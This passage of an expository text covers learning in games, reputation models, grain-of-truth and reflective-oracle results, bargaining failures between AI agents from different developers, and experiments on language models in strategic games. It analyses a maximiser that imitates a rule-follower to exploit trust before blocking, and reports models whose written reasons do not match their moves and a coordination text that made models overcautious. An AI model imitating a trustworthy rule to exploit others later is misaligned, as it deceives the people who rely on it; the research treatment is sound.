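Help is twice as likely under the rule as under the maximiser, so each time C helps, both observers double their odds on the rule. Blocking is three times as likely under the maximiser, so each time C blocks, they divide their odds by three. After 4 helps and 6 blocks, they have multiplied their odds by 2⁴/3⁶, or about 0.022. A's odds fall from 9 to 0.198, and B's fall from 0.111 to 0.0024.

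| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rule at the start | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the rule after ten decisions | 0.165 | 0.002 |
| Probability that C helps next, at the start | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Probability that C helps next, after ten decisions | 0.47 | 0.40 |

A's odds always remain 81 times B's, because each piece of evidence multiplies both by the same factor. But if C is the maximiser, both sets of odds shrink towards zero, and the ratio between them stops mattering. A typically needs to see about 18 decisions to become 99% sure that C is the maximiser.

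A and B move closer because they agree about what each procedure would do. If A instead thought that a maximiser would help only 10% of the time, A would find four helps in ten unlikely under either hypothesis. A's probability for the rule would then fall only to 0.82, while B's would fall to 0.002, leaving them slightly further apart than before the ten decisions.

### When neither hypothesis is true

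C may follow some third procedure that neither observer has considered. The evidence then favours whichever hypothesis fits less badly. With the original probabilities of 80% and 40%, it favours the rule if C helps more than about 61% of the time, and the maximiser if C helps less often.

Suppose C actually helps 65% of the time. Both observers become certain of the rule and wrongly agree that C will help 80% of the time. If A alone could start ventures with C, with the payoffs from the joining game, it would expect to gain 0.4 per venture but would lose 0.05 on average. More evidence would make A more confident instead of correcting the mistake.

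C might also alternate between helping and blocking. Both observers would become certain that C was the maximiser and would expect a 40% chance of help in every round, even though they could predict C's next move perfectly from its last one.

### A maximiser that imitates the rule

So far, C has not cared what anyone concludes from its behaviour. Now suppose ten people decide in turn whether to start a venture with C, each seeing how C treated the earlier ones. Each has A's payoffs from the joining game, so they start a venture only if they think the probability that C will help is at least 2/3. C now earns 3 from each venture if it doesn't help and 2 if it does. C may be following a rule, which here is to help every time.

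If a maximising C blocks, everyone learns that it is not following the rule and nobody starts another venture, so C gets 3 and then nothing. If all ten people think there is a 0.9 probability that C follows the rule, C does better by helping the first nine and blocking the tenth, which earns it 9 × 2 + 3 = 21.

C can do this to some extent even if all ten people give the rule a probability of only 0.1. In one equilibrium, a maximising C always helps the first four people and starts blocking with some probability from the fifth. The first four people start their ventures even though they think C is probably a maximiser, because they know C wants to protect its reputation. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson developed the first models of this kind in 1982.

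The rule-follower and the maximiser behave identically during those first four rounds, so an observer who understands C's incentive learns nothing about which one C is. A would stay at 0.9 and B at 0.1. An observer who thinks a maximiser would help only 40% of the time would become steadily more confident that C follows the rule, and would be badly surprised when C stopped imitating a rule-follower.

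### Convergence when beliefs do not exclude actual play

A player can spread its prior over a large set of strategies instead of just two hypotheses. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that this leads to equilibrium under one main condition. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the setting, in which players repeat one game forever, see one another's actions, know their own payoffs and choose best responses to their beliefs.

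The condition is that any event with positive probability under the players' real strategies must also have positive probability under each player's beliefs. Then, for every ε above zero, play is certain to eventually become and remain close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategy.

The players can meet this condition by giving one another's true strategies positive probability, which economists call a grain of truth. If a player gives the true strategies prior probability w, the probability it assigns to any record of play is at least w times the true probability. Each noticeably wrong forecast tends to reduce the ratio of the assigned probability to the true one. If such forecasts kept occurring, the ratio would eventually fall below w, so they must become rare.

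This argument applies only to moves that occur, so players can keep disagreeing about moves they never observe. The theorem also does not establish how many rounds convergence takes.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example based on the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, defecting is always better for the individual, but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player thinks the other will cooperate until some round t, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to the values of t, its best response is another strategy of the same form. Each player's real strategy is therefore one the other considered possible. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

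The example stops working if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, because the best response to beliefs about the larger set is no longer in the set. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

In a 2006 paper on equilibria in interactive POMDPs, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz extended the convergence result to those models under a similar condition, but found it difficult to find natural initial beliefs that met it.

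### Why learning and optimising conflict

John Nachbar showed in 1997 why large sets are hard to find. Wyeth and colleagues report that no set of strategies can meet all of these conditions in repeated games such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other.
- Caution and symmetry: the set includes simple variants of its strategies, such as those that swap heads and tails.
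- Purity: for every strategy that randomises, the set also contains a definite strategy whose every move the first would make with at least some minimum probability.
- Consistency: each player has a nearly best response in the set.

Suppose the player who wants a match has a deterministic strategy that is in the set and is a best response to its beliefs. By caution and symmetry, the set also includes a strategy for the opponent that works out the same move and then plays the other side of the coin. If the first player learns to predict this opponent, it knows in each round which side will win, but its strategy still plays the losing side, so the strategy was not a best response, which contradicts the assumption.

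In *An Impossible Trinity for Interactive Epistemology*, Zambrano (2005) calls this opponent an "evil twin" and applies the idea to games played only once. He considers decision rules, which specify what a player would do for each set of beliefs it might have.

In his main example, two firms each choose how much to produce. For illustration, let the price be 13 minus total output and let each unit cost 1. A firm that expects its rival to produce q should then produce (12 − q)/2. Suppose each firm is certain that its rival will produce a fixed amount, whatever the rival expects. If both expect 4, both produce 4, which is the Nash equilibrium, and both forecasts are correct. But each firm is wrong about how its rival decides, because the rival also bases its output on a forecast.

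A firm can try to fix this by considering rivals that respond to their own forecasts. Its own best response then depends on what it thinks its rival expects, so its decision rule is more complicated than any it considered for the rival.

Zambrano proves a general version for two-player games in which neither player has an action that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. If the decision rules that the players consider possible are diverse enough, and for any pair of rules it is possible for one player to predict the other, then none of those rules is rational. Players who are certain that these conditions hold are certain that their opponents are not using a rational rule.

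This does not contradict Aumann and Brandenburger, whose conditions concern players' actions and their conjectures about actions. Zambrano's diversity condition is demanding because a player must have enough possible beliefs to match every combination of a rule and a set of beliefs for the opponent. The result does not apply to the original joining game because blocking is always best for C there, so a person can identify C's rational choice without knowing C's beliefs.

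### An oracle that all players share

Leike and colleagues solve the grain-of-truth problem by allowing agents to be more than ordinary programs. They start from the fact that two ordinary programs cannot predict each other by simulation. If A's program runs C's program, which runs A's program, neither finishes.

They give every program access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random. T may itself consult the oracle.

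A program can ask the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then output the opposite of the answer. This creates no paradox, because the oracle can answer by tossing a fair coin. The program then outputs each number half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly when the two probabilities are equal.

To choose between two actions worth V₁ and V₂, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2. The player then asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. The answer identifies the better action. If the two are equally good, the oracle answers at random and the player follows that answer.

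The resulting set contains every strategy that a program can compute using coin tosses and the oracle. This includes all ordinary computable strategies and best responses to beliefs about the set itself. Purity fails because the set also contains a strategy that goes through a list of all programs and, in round t, does the opposite of the oracle's answer about what program t would do. Every definite strategy in the set is on the list, so this strategy differs from it in at least one round.

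Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a related objection in 2001. A rational player in matching pennies randomises only if it values heads and tails exactly equally. If the payoffs varied by small random amounts, exact ties would almost never occur. The players would stop randomising, and they could not be rational and also learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of strategies is countable, which rules out arbitrary changes to payoffs, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to produce exact ties.

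A grain of truth is not enough if players do not know what game they are playing. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The first wins two-thirds of the time and the second wins one-third. Either could do better by playing differently, but each is nearly certain that any change would reduce its reward to zero forever. Neither experiments, so neither finds out that this is false.

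Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling. A player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Players then explore enough that in any computable game, known or not, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response approaches 1. An ordinary program can approximate some reflective oracles by repeatedly improving its answers, although its output never shows how close those answers are.

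Wyeth and colleagues add a proof that the 2016 paper only suggested. Ordinary Bayesian players with beliefs over the oracle's set of strategies meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition if they know the repeated game they are playing, so they converge without Thompson sampling. They do not need to know that the others are Bayesian.

All of these results require every player to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and say it is hard to see how to justify it, although they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. With a shared oracle, A and B can disagree about which program C is running, but they always get compatible answers about what a given program would do. In the example with ten decisions, A and B needed this kind of agreement for the evidence to bring their views together.

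## Bargaining between AI agents built by different developers

AI agents from different companies will not share an oracle, and two of them may have to negotiate an important deal before either has had time to learn how the other behaves. The post *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* argues that such agents can do badly together even if each is good at pursuing its own developer's goals. Their developers may have given them different priors about their counterparts, or trained them to play different equilibria. The post treats deployment as a game in which each developer's only move is to choose a learning algorithm that then acts on its behalf. An algorithm's payoff depends on which other algorithms it meets, so a developer cannot find out whether its agent is safe by testing it in isolation.

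### Two agents that both commit

Suppose two agents are dividing a surplus. Each either commits to a large demand or yields, without seeing the other's choice. The table shows one agent's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | The other yields | The other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | 3 | −2 |
| Yield | 2 | 1 |

If the other agent yields with probability q, committing is worth 3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2, and yielding is worth 2q + (1 − q) = q + 1. Committing is therefore better if q is above 0.75.

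Now suppose both agents maximise their expected payoffs, but each believes there is an 80% chance that the other follows a fixed procedure of yielding and a 20% chance that it will commit. Each expects 2.0 from committing and 1.8 from yielding, so both commit and each gets −2.

No Nash equilibrium makes it likely that both agents commit. In two of the equilibria, one agent commits and the other yields. In the third, each commits with probability 0.25, which leaves the other indifferent between committing and yielding. The probability that both commit is then 0.25² = 0.0625, and each agent's expected payoff is 1.75.

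A common prior would not necessarily have prevented the clash, because the agents also need that prior to be roughly correct. Both agents could have taken their 80% from a prior in which each agent independently follows the yielding procedure with probability 0.8. If that prior were accurate, only 4% of encounters would be between two maximisers, and committing would earn a maximiser 2.0 on average. But if all developers build maximisers, every encounter ends with −2 for both.

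The agents can also clash when each is right about how the other decides. Suppose both know that both are maximisers, but each developer has trained its agent on the equilibrium in which its own agent commits. Both agents then commit and get −2, although each is correctly playing its part in a Nash equilibrium.

Repeated games usually have many more equilibria. In the post's example, where the players have unequal payoffs, they could take turns getting their way, for average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5, or divide the turns 12 to 7, which gives both about 0.9. Either arrangement can be an equilibrium if the players punish departures from it, but an agent trained on one may punish an agent that is following the other.

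### A threat that neither side wants carried out

In the post's main example, a threatener demands resources from a target and says it has committed to carrying out a threat if the target refuses. A bluffer would say the same, so the statement is not evidence of commitment. Suppose, for illustration, that the target loses 2 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. The target gives in if it thinks the threatener is committed with probability above 0.2. A threatener that can commit does so only if it expects the target to give in.

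Suppose the threatener thinks the target assigns a probability of 0.3 to the threatener being committed, when the target really assigns 0.1. The threatener commits, but the target refuses because it expects to lose 1 by refusing and 2 by giving in. The threatener then carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. The threatener knows whether it is committed, so it is mistaken only about what the target believes.

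If both openly used the same probability, nobody would carry out a threat. The target would give in if the probability were above 0.2, and the threatener would not commit if it were below 0.2. However, extortion would always work above 0.2, so the target's developer has a reason to argue for a lower probability.

### What developers could agree on

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* suggests three remedies, each of which requires less cooperation than the one before.

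- The developers build a single agent together.
- They deploy separate agents but choose all the learning algorithms together, so that the algorithms are in equilibrium and produce an outcome that every developer accepts.
- They agree only on procedures for high-stakes encounters. These cover how to judge whether a proposal is fair, how to punish an agent that breaks a deal, and how to set a common prior.

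The agents could set a common prior by averaging their probabilities, but then each would have an incentive to misreport its own. The post suggests that developers instead agree in advance on a loss function, a formula that measures how badly a probability fits the data both agents have seen. Both agents then use the probability with the lowest loss.

Suppose the shared data show that 12 of 30 similar agents followed a yielding procedure. A standard loss function would then give a probability of 0.4 that an agent follows one. This corrects the 80% in the commitment game, but a maximiser still has to predict what another maximiser will do. In one equilibrium, the first agent commits if it is a maximiser and the second always yields, and in another the roles are reversed. In a third, every maximiser commits with probability 0.25/0.6, or about 0.42, so two maximisers clash about 17% of the time.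 The developers therefore need to agree on an equilibrium as well as a prior.

One commenter objected that developers who could coordinate this far could deploy one agent or, if they had to deploy two, give them matching priors and equilibria. On this view, the problems arise only when an agent does not know who its partner is. The post's author grants that a single agent would remove the enforcement problem, but says it is unclear how likely developers are to build one, so remedies that need less cooperation also matter. Someone added in the comments that developers may be able to agree on far fewer cases than their agents could encounter, and that agents can know a lot about their partners and still fail to coordinate.

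The objection is strongest against the second remedy, because developers who specify every algorithm together have already done much of the work of building one agent. It is weaker against the third, because rival companies can agree on an arbitrator without merging, and their agents could likewise share a procedure for disputes.

### Mistaken beliefs and different ideas of fairness

Agents may also fail to reach a deal because they disagree about what is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two agents each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0.

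Choosing B gives the larger total payoff, while choosing S gives the worse-off agent more. Tossing a shared coin to choose between them gives the agents 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their average payoffs. Each of these three options is best under a different welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how good they are for the group. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when developers train their agents on incompatible welfare functions.

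They assume that both agents have the same correct model of the game, including each other's payoffs. In the commitment game, an agent that learned its counterpart was about to commit would yield, because it would get 1 instead of −2. In this game, telling each agent which welfare function the other uses would not settle which should give way. If both gave way at once, they would still choose differently and get 0.

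Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In games with several defensible outcomes, they did slightly worse with partners that used the same welfare function and much worse with partners that used a different one. In one game, some agents mistook their partners' moves for cheating, and punished them, because the moves served a different idea of fairness.

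Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. If an agent detected that its counterpart was using a different function, it picked again at random from its own set instead of punishing. Coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets did not overlap. But a flexible agent that meets an agent with only one acceptable function ends up using that function. Developers who choose these sets therefore face a version of the commitment game themselves, in which accepting only their favourite function is like committing and accepting several is like yielding. They can be just as wrong about how flexible other agents will be.

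### What disclosure would settle

If both developers in the commitment game disclosed their agents' procedures, each agent would learn that the other was a maximiser. Disclosure would correct the mistaken 80%, but it would not determine which of the three equilibria the agents played. If they played the symmetric equilibrium, they would clash 6.25% of the time instead of every time.

Agents could also read each other's code and respond to it. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study games in which each player submits a program that receives the other's program as input. In a program equilibrium, neither player can gain by submitting a different program. They prove that every Nash equilibrium without randomisation is also a program equilibrium, because players can submit programs that ignore their input. "Always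 commit" against "always yield" is therefore still an equilibrium, whichever agent commits.

Disclosure adds new equilibria. For example, a developer can submit a program that yields if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise commits. If both developers submit it, both agents yield and each gets 2. A developer that submitted any other program would face an agent that commits, and would get at most 1. Without disclosure, mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because either agent could gain by committing.

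This program fails if two developers write the same idea in different code, because both agents then commit. A program that yields whenever it can prove that the other will yield does not need the other's code to match its own. Duclaux and colleagues describe a similar program for the prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of it cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each is trying to prove something about a program that is doing the same. The same argument works for yielding.

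Agents will often know less than this about each other. Duclaux and colleagues model partial disclosure by giving each program a probability distribution over the other's possible programs instead of its actual code. The distribution depends on the other's actual program but need not identify it. Their definition does not require the distribution to be accurate, so it could also represent an agent that is wrong about the other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the practical objections that developers may be unable to reveal source code and that their agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

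Language models can read short strategic programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time even without comments or informative class names. Models were less accurate on programs that randomise. Bargaining agents would be harder to predict, because their counterparts are also trying to predict them. If an agent's decisions come from a neural network, its developer has no short program to disclose.

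Information about one version of an agent may not apply to the next. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, but the later GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6.3% of the time. Google's models changed in the opposite direction, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A prior fitted to the older models' behaviour would be badly wrong about the newer ones.

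A model's cooperation rate also did not predict how hard it bargained. When models from different developers met, their average demands were mostly between 32% and 51% of the total. Demands in that range would usually be compatible, so the models do not seem especially prone to the clash in the commitment game.

### Testing an agreed procedure on language models

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the post's third remedy. In its game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. They win 10 together if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can send a free signal by leaving a light off or turning it on, or she can give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also quit for a small reward.

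Removing the wall guarantees a total of 5. If Bob always guesses after a signal, signalling is better only when he has more than a 75% chance of interpreting it correctly. The rules don't specify whether "on" means cat or dog. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that the choice was arbitrary but turned the light on for a cat. GPT-5.2 decided that "on" naturally meant dog.

One of the smaller comparisons used Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2. Each model played Alice with each of the four, including itself, as Bob, for a total of 16 pairings. Each pairing played five games under each of three conditions.

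| What the models received | Average score | Range across pairings |
|---|---|---|
| The rules only | 3.3 | −1 to 7 |
| The rules and examples of good coordination in other games | 4.3 | −1 to 7 |
| The rules and a shared text about coordination | 5.0 | 5 to 5 |

The shared text told models to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention. It did not mention the game, so developers could agree on the text without knowing which situations their agents would face. Each pairing played only five games, so the individual scores in the first two rows are unreliable, but all 80 games with the shared text ended with exactly 5.

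The text also made models too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, players can establish a convention early and use it to win 10 points in each later round. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 points without the text and 50 with it, because with the text they gave up points to reveal the answer in every round.

More capable models do not reliably avoid the problem. When Hayler and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol play Alice without the text, it relied on the light at least about 90% of the time, however much it reasoned. Claude Opus 5 relied on the light every time at low reasoning effort, but only 26% of the time at high effort.

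Alice and Bob always receive the same reward, so this experiment tests whether agents can coordinate on an equilibrium but not whether they can resolve a conflict of interest. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models from the same family coordinated better with each other when they could not communicate. But in negotiations where the agents' goals conflicted, *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) found that every pair of different models did better than two copies of the stronger model in the pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, for example, achieved 79.8% of the possible joint payoff. The advantage of mixed pairs shrank as the agents' goals became more compatible.

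## Experiments on what people and language models expect of each other

Someone who plays differently after learning that their opponent is a chatbot may expect it to choose differently than a person would, or may care less about how they treat it. An observer who sees only their choices may not be able to tell which.

In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns Ann more whatever the other player does, so if she wants only points, her beliefs about the other player don't affect her choice. But they can if she values mutual cooperation with a person as if it were worth 3 extra points. If she thinks the person will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth 6q to her and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 4q + 1, so she cooperates if q is above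 0.5. If she then defects against a chatbot, she may think it is less likely than a person to cooperate, or she may not value cooperating with a machine.

An experimenter can separate these explanations in several ways.

- Show Ann the other player's move before she chooses. If she still treats a cooperative chatbot worse than a cooperative person, the reason is a preference.
- Pay Ann for accurate predictions of what people and chatbots will do, then check whether her choices fit her predictions.
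- Use a game in which everyone who wants to win has the same best choice if they have the same beliefs.

The guessing game from the section on levels of reasoning, in which the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins, is of the last kind. Ann's best guess is the same against people and chatbots if she expects the same numbers from both, even though she may enjoy beating people more. In 2012, Marina Agranov and colleagues found that people picked lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. Further reasoning leads to lower numbers, towards the equilibrium in which everyone picks 0, so this suggests that people expected graduate students to reason further.

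### Students against chatbots

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) compares how the same people played the guessing game against humans and against language models. The participants were 72 students, none from the economics department. They were paid according to their results and earned £17 on average, including £5 for turning up.

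The students first played six versions of the game against each other, in random order. In the main version, three players competed for £3, which they split if they tied. The students then predicted one another's choices. Finally, they played the main version once against ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody learned any results until the end.

| | Against students | Against chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Average number | 29 | 23 |
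| Average number, leaving out zeros | 30.5 | 27.2 |
| Share who chose 0 | 4.2% | 15.3% |

Half the students chose a lower number against the chatbots than against people, by 18.2 on average, and about 38% chose a higher one, by 7.3 on average. The students therefore seem to have disagreed about how the same two chatbots would guess, including whether the chatbots' guesses would be higher or lower than people's.

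Every student faced the chatbots last, so some may have chosen lower numbers because they had thought about the game for longer. In one of the four sessions, the main version was the first game the students played. Without that session, the difference in average numbers falls from 6 to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. The share choosing 0 still rises from 5.6% to 16.7%, but with a p-value of 0.066. If half the students had faced the chatbots first, the experiment would have separated the effect of the opponent from the effect of practice.

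Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute much of the shift to students with high strategic ability. To qualify, a student had to choose 0 in at least one two-player version, where 0 can never lose, win a nine-player game when shown the other players' numbers, and make a choice that fitted their own predictions. Twelve students met all three conditions. About 36% of the able group and 10% of the rest chose 0 against the chatbots (p = 0.066). But that comparison includes 17 able students instead of 12, so the evidence that ability explains the shift is weak.

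### What a choice of zero reveals

Eleven students chose 0 against the chatbots. Asked why, six said that the chatbots could work out the equilibrium. Four expected the chatbots to cooperate by choosing 0, so that everyone would share the prize. Both groups predicted the same number but disagreed about how the chatbots would arrive at it.

They were also wrong about the number. Barak and Costa-Gomes had GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 play the game in advance, and both chose 50. Any number below 50 wins against two opponents who choose 50. A student who chose 0 brought the average down to 33.3 and the target to 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50, so these students won despite their mistake.

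More generally, if both opponents choose the same number a, a player who chooses 0 makes the target 4a/9, which is closer to 0 than to a. The player therefore wins unless a is also 0, in which case everyone ties. A student who thought that two chatbots would give the same answer could therefore choose 0 without knowing what that answer would be, so the choice alone does not show that the student expected the chatbots to be rational. The students' explanations help, but the students wrote them after choosing and were not paid for accuracy.

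Paid predictions could have settled the question, but Barak and Costa-Gomes collected them only for human opponents. Students predicted each other's choices in a two-player game in which the lower number always wins. Each student spread 17 tokens, one for each other student in the session, over 20 ranges of numbers. Only 17 of the 72 students chose a number that fitted their predictions, and 12 of those chose 0, which is right whatever one predicts. Yet 59 of the 72 could find a winning number in the nine-player game when they saw what everyone else had chosen. Most students could therefore respond to known numbers, but they responded less well to their own predictions.

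### Telling language models whom they face

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave the guessing game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt had three versions, which differed only in whether the opponents were "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you". All three asked the model to think step by step, then give its reasoning and a guess. Each model answered each version 50 times, for 4,200 trials in total.

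The table shows the guesses of 21 models that guessed significantly lower against AI models than against humans.

| Opponents named in the prompt | Median guess | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 20 | 19.0 |
| Other AI models | 0 | 5.4 |
| AI models like you | 0 | 3.7 |

The average gap between humans and other AI models is 2.58 times the standard deviation of the gaps across models, which is the effect size. But Kim calculated this only for the 21 models that were grouped together because they had such a gap. Adding the medians of the other seven reduces the effect size to about 1.6, which is still large.

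The evidence that models expect more of their own kind than of other AI models is weaker. The average difference in medians is 1.15 points, with an effect size of 0.65. Thirteen of the 21 models had the same median in both cases, and for 12 of those it was 0, the lowest possible value.

Kim interprets these differences as self-awareness and says that the models rank themselves as most rational, followed by other AI models and then humans. But a model could expect AI models to play the equilibrium and humans not to without having any view of itself. It could also have learned from published experiments that a guess of around 20 does well against people. Kim classified GPT-4.1 Nano as lacking self-awareness because its median guess was 0 against all three opponents, but a model that expected everyone to be rational would make the same guesses.

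The models also seem to disagree about what "other AI models" would do. Thirteen had a median guess of 0, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 50. On a rough calculation from Kim's figures, if all 28 had played one another, the average guess would have been about 9 and the target about 6, so a guess of 0 would have been too low. However, Kim did not ask the models to predict their opponents' guesses, so a model that guessed 50 may have had no view of its opponents.

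### Copies in a public-goods game

In a public-goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) studies self-recognition by language models in a repeated version of this game.

Contributing more when playing with copies of oneself is harder to interpret than guessing lower against them. Suppose four players have 10 points each, and the experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally. Each point a player contributes returns only half a point to that player. In a single round, a player that wants only points for itself should therefore contribute nothing, if its choice has no bearing on what the others do.

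A model that contributes more when it plays with copies of itself may care about the copies' points. It may also expect them to do whatever it does, in which case contributing everything gives each player 20 points instead of 10. If the game is repeated, it may instead expect the copies to reward it in later rounds. An experimenter could rule out both expectations by telling the model, in a final round, what the copies had already contributed. Any extra contribution would then suggest that the model cares about the copies' points.

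### Written reasons in the prisoner's dilemma

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, asked models to explain each move before making it in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The players included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The tournaments used the payoffs from Ann's game, and each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. The models wrote almost 32,000 explanations.

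Two language models, one of them Claude 3 Haiku, then classified a tenth of these explanations by whether they contained a hypothesis about the opponent. Where the two agreed, about three-quarters of the explanations contained one. But they disagreed in 424 cases, mostly because they had different standards. One required a claim about the opponent's strategy, such as that it seemed to be playing tit-for-tat. The other also accepted any reasoning that depended on past moves, such as "since they have cooperated, I will". A model that follows a fixed rule of its own and has no view of how its opponent decides could also give this second kind of explanation.

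Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the explanations are part of how the models decide, because the models write them before they move and what they write correlates with their moves. After a defection, for example, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time when they discussed the opponent's strategy and never when they did not, though the second result rests on only about 23 explanations. The correlation could also arise without the writing causing the move, if a hostile record leads a model both to write about hostility and to defect.

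In one explanation, Gemini correctly noted that its opponent was alternating between cooperating and defecting, and predicted that the opponent would defect next. It then argued that defecting was best whatever the opponent did, so by that reasoning its move did not depend on the prediction.

In another case, GPT-4o mini gave a reason that did not support its move. When matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, it cooperated 95.7% of the time, and in one match it wrote that this could build trust. But defecting is better against any opponent that is about to cooperate, whatever that opponent would do later, because it gains 2 points immediately and cooperating can't make up the difference. A player can always get at least 1 point a round by defecting and can never get more than 5. Only a third of a round remains on average after the current one, so cooperating now can improve the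 player's later score by at most 4/3 of a point on average.

An optimistic belief about its opponents cannot by itself explain why GPT-4o mini cooperated. It had instructions to maximise its score, so it may have miscalculated, or it may have had a tendency to cooperate that the instructions did not override. When the chance of a match ending after each round is only 10%, however, cooperating could reflect a reasonable belief about opponents. Against an opponent that stops cooperating forever after one defection, always cooperating earns about 30 points, ignoring the tournament's limit of 30 rounds, while always defecting earns about 14. Varying the length of the matches can therefore help to separate beliefs from a general tendency to cooperate.

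Payne and Alloui-Cros also point to a match in which Gemini cooperated after wrongly calculating that the game would last four rounds on average instead of 1.33. This fits their view that the calculation influenced the move, but it is a single case. A stronger test would be to change the written calculation and see whether the move changed. Even if it did, that would show only that the text affected the move, not that the original calculation reflected a belief the model already had.

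### Beliefs read from internal states

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for beliefs inside three models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In their main experiments, each model played a repeated game with two actions, A and B, against an opponent that chose A with a fixed probability. The model saw the payoffs and all past moves, but not that probability.

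As a language model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Sobotka and colleagues recorded these just before the model chose its action. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the opponent's true probabilities, and tested it on games that were not used to fit it. They also asked the model for the same probabilities. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. Across this game, a version of poker and a game about a hidden identity, this was true for four of the five quantities tested.

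A probe might do the inference itself instead of finding it in the model. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues fitted another linear predictor directly to the payoffs and past moves. It estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probes did, but those probabilities are close to a simple count of the opponent's past moves. It identified the game's equilibrium, and which of two types the opponent was, no better than chance. The probes did better on both, so the models must have computed something towards those answers.

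The experiments on opponent types come closest to a disagreement about procedure. In the easiest version, the prompt gave two possible strategies, such as playing A 28% or 63% of the time. Probes on the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the hardest version, the prompt gave two possible sets of payoffs instead of strategies, so the model had to work out how an equilibrium player would behave under each. Accuracy was below 65% and sometimes close to chance. B has to take the same extra step in the joining game to work out what a maximising C will do.

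The models also became worse at learning from evidence as a game went on. With the two strategies above, seeing the opponent play A should multiply the odds on the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25. The probes showed that Llama's beliefs changed by about the right amount early in a game but too little later. If two observers who started with different views of an opponent updated like this, they would take longer to agree.

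### Whether actions follow beliefs

Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned by choosing the best response to the beliefs that the probes found. This would have beaten the model's actual play in about 95% of games. The size of the gain matters more than its frequency, because the model's play counts as worse even if it had only a small chance of choosing the worse action. Llama's own play achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random choice, and responding optimally to the beliefs found by the probe would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

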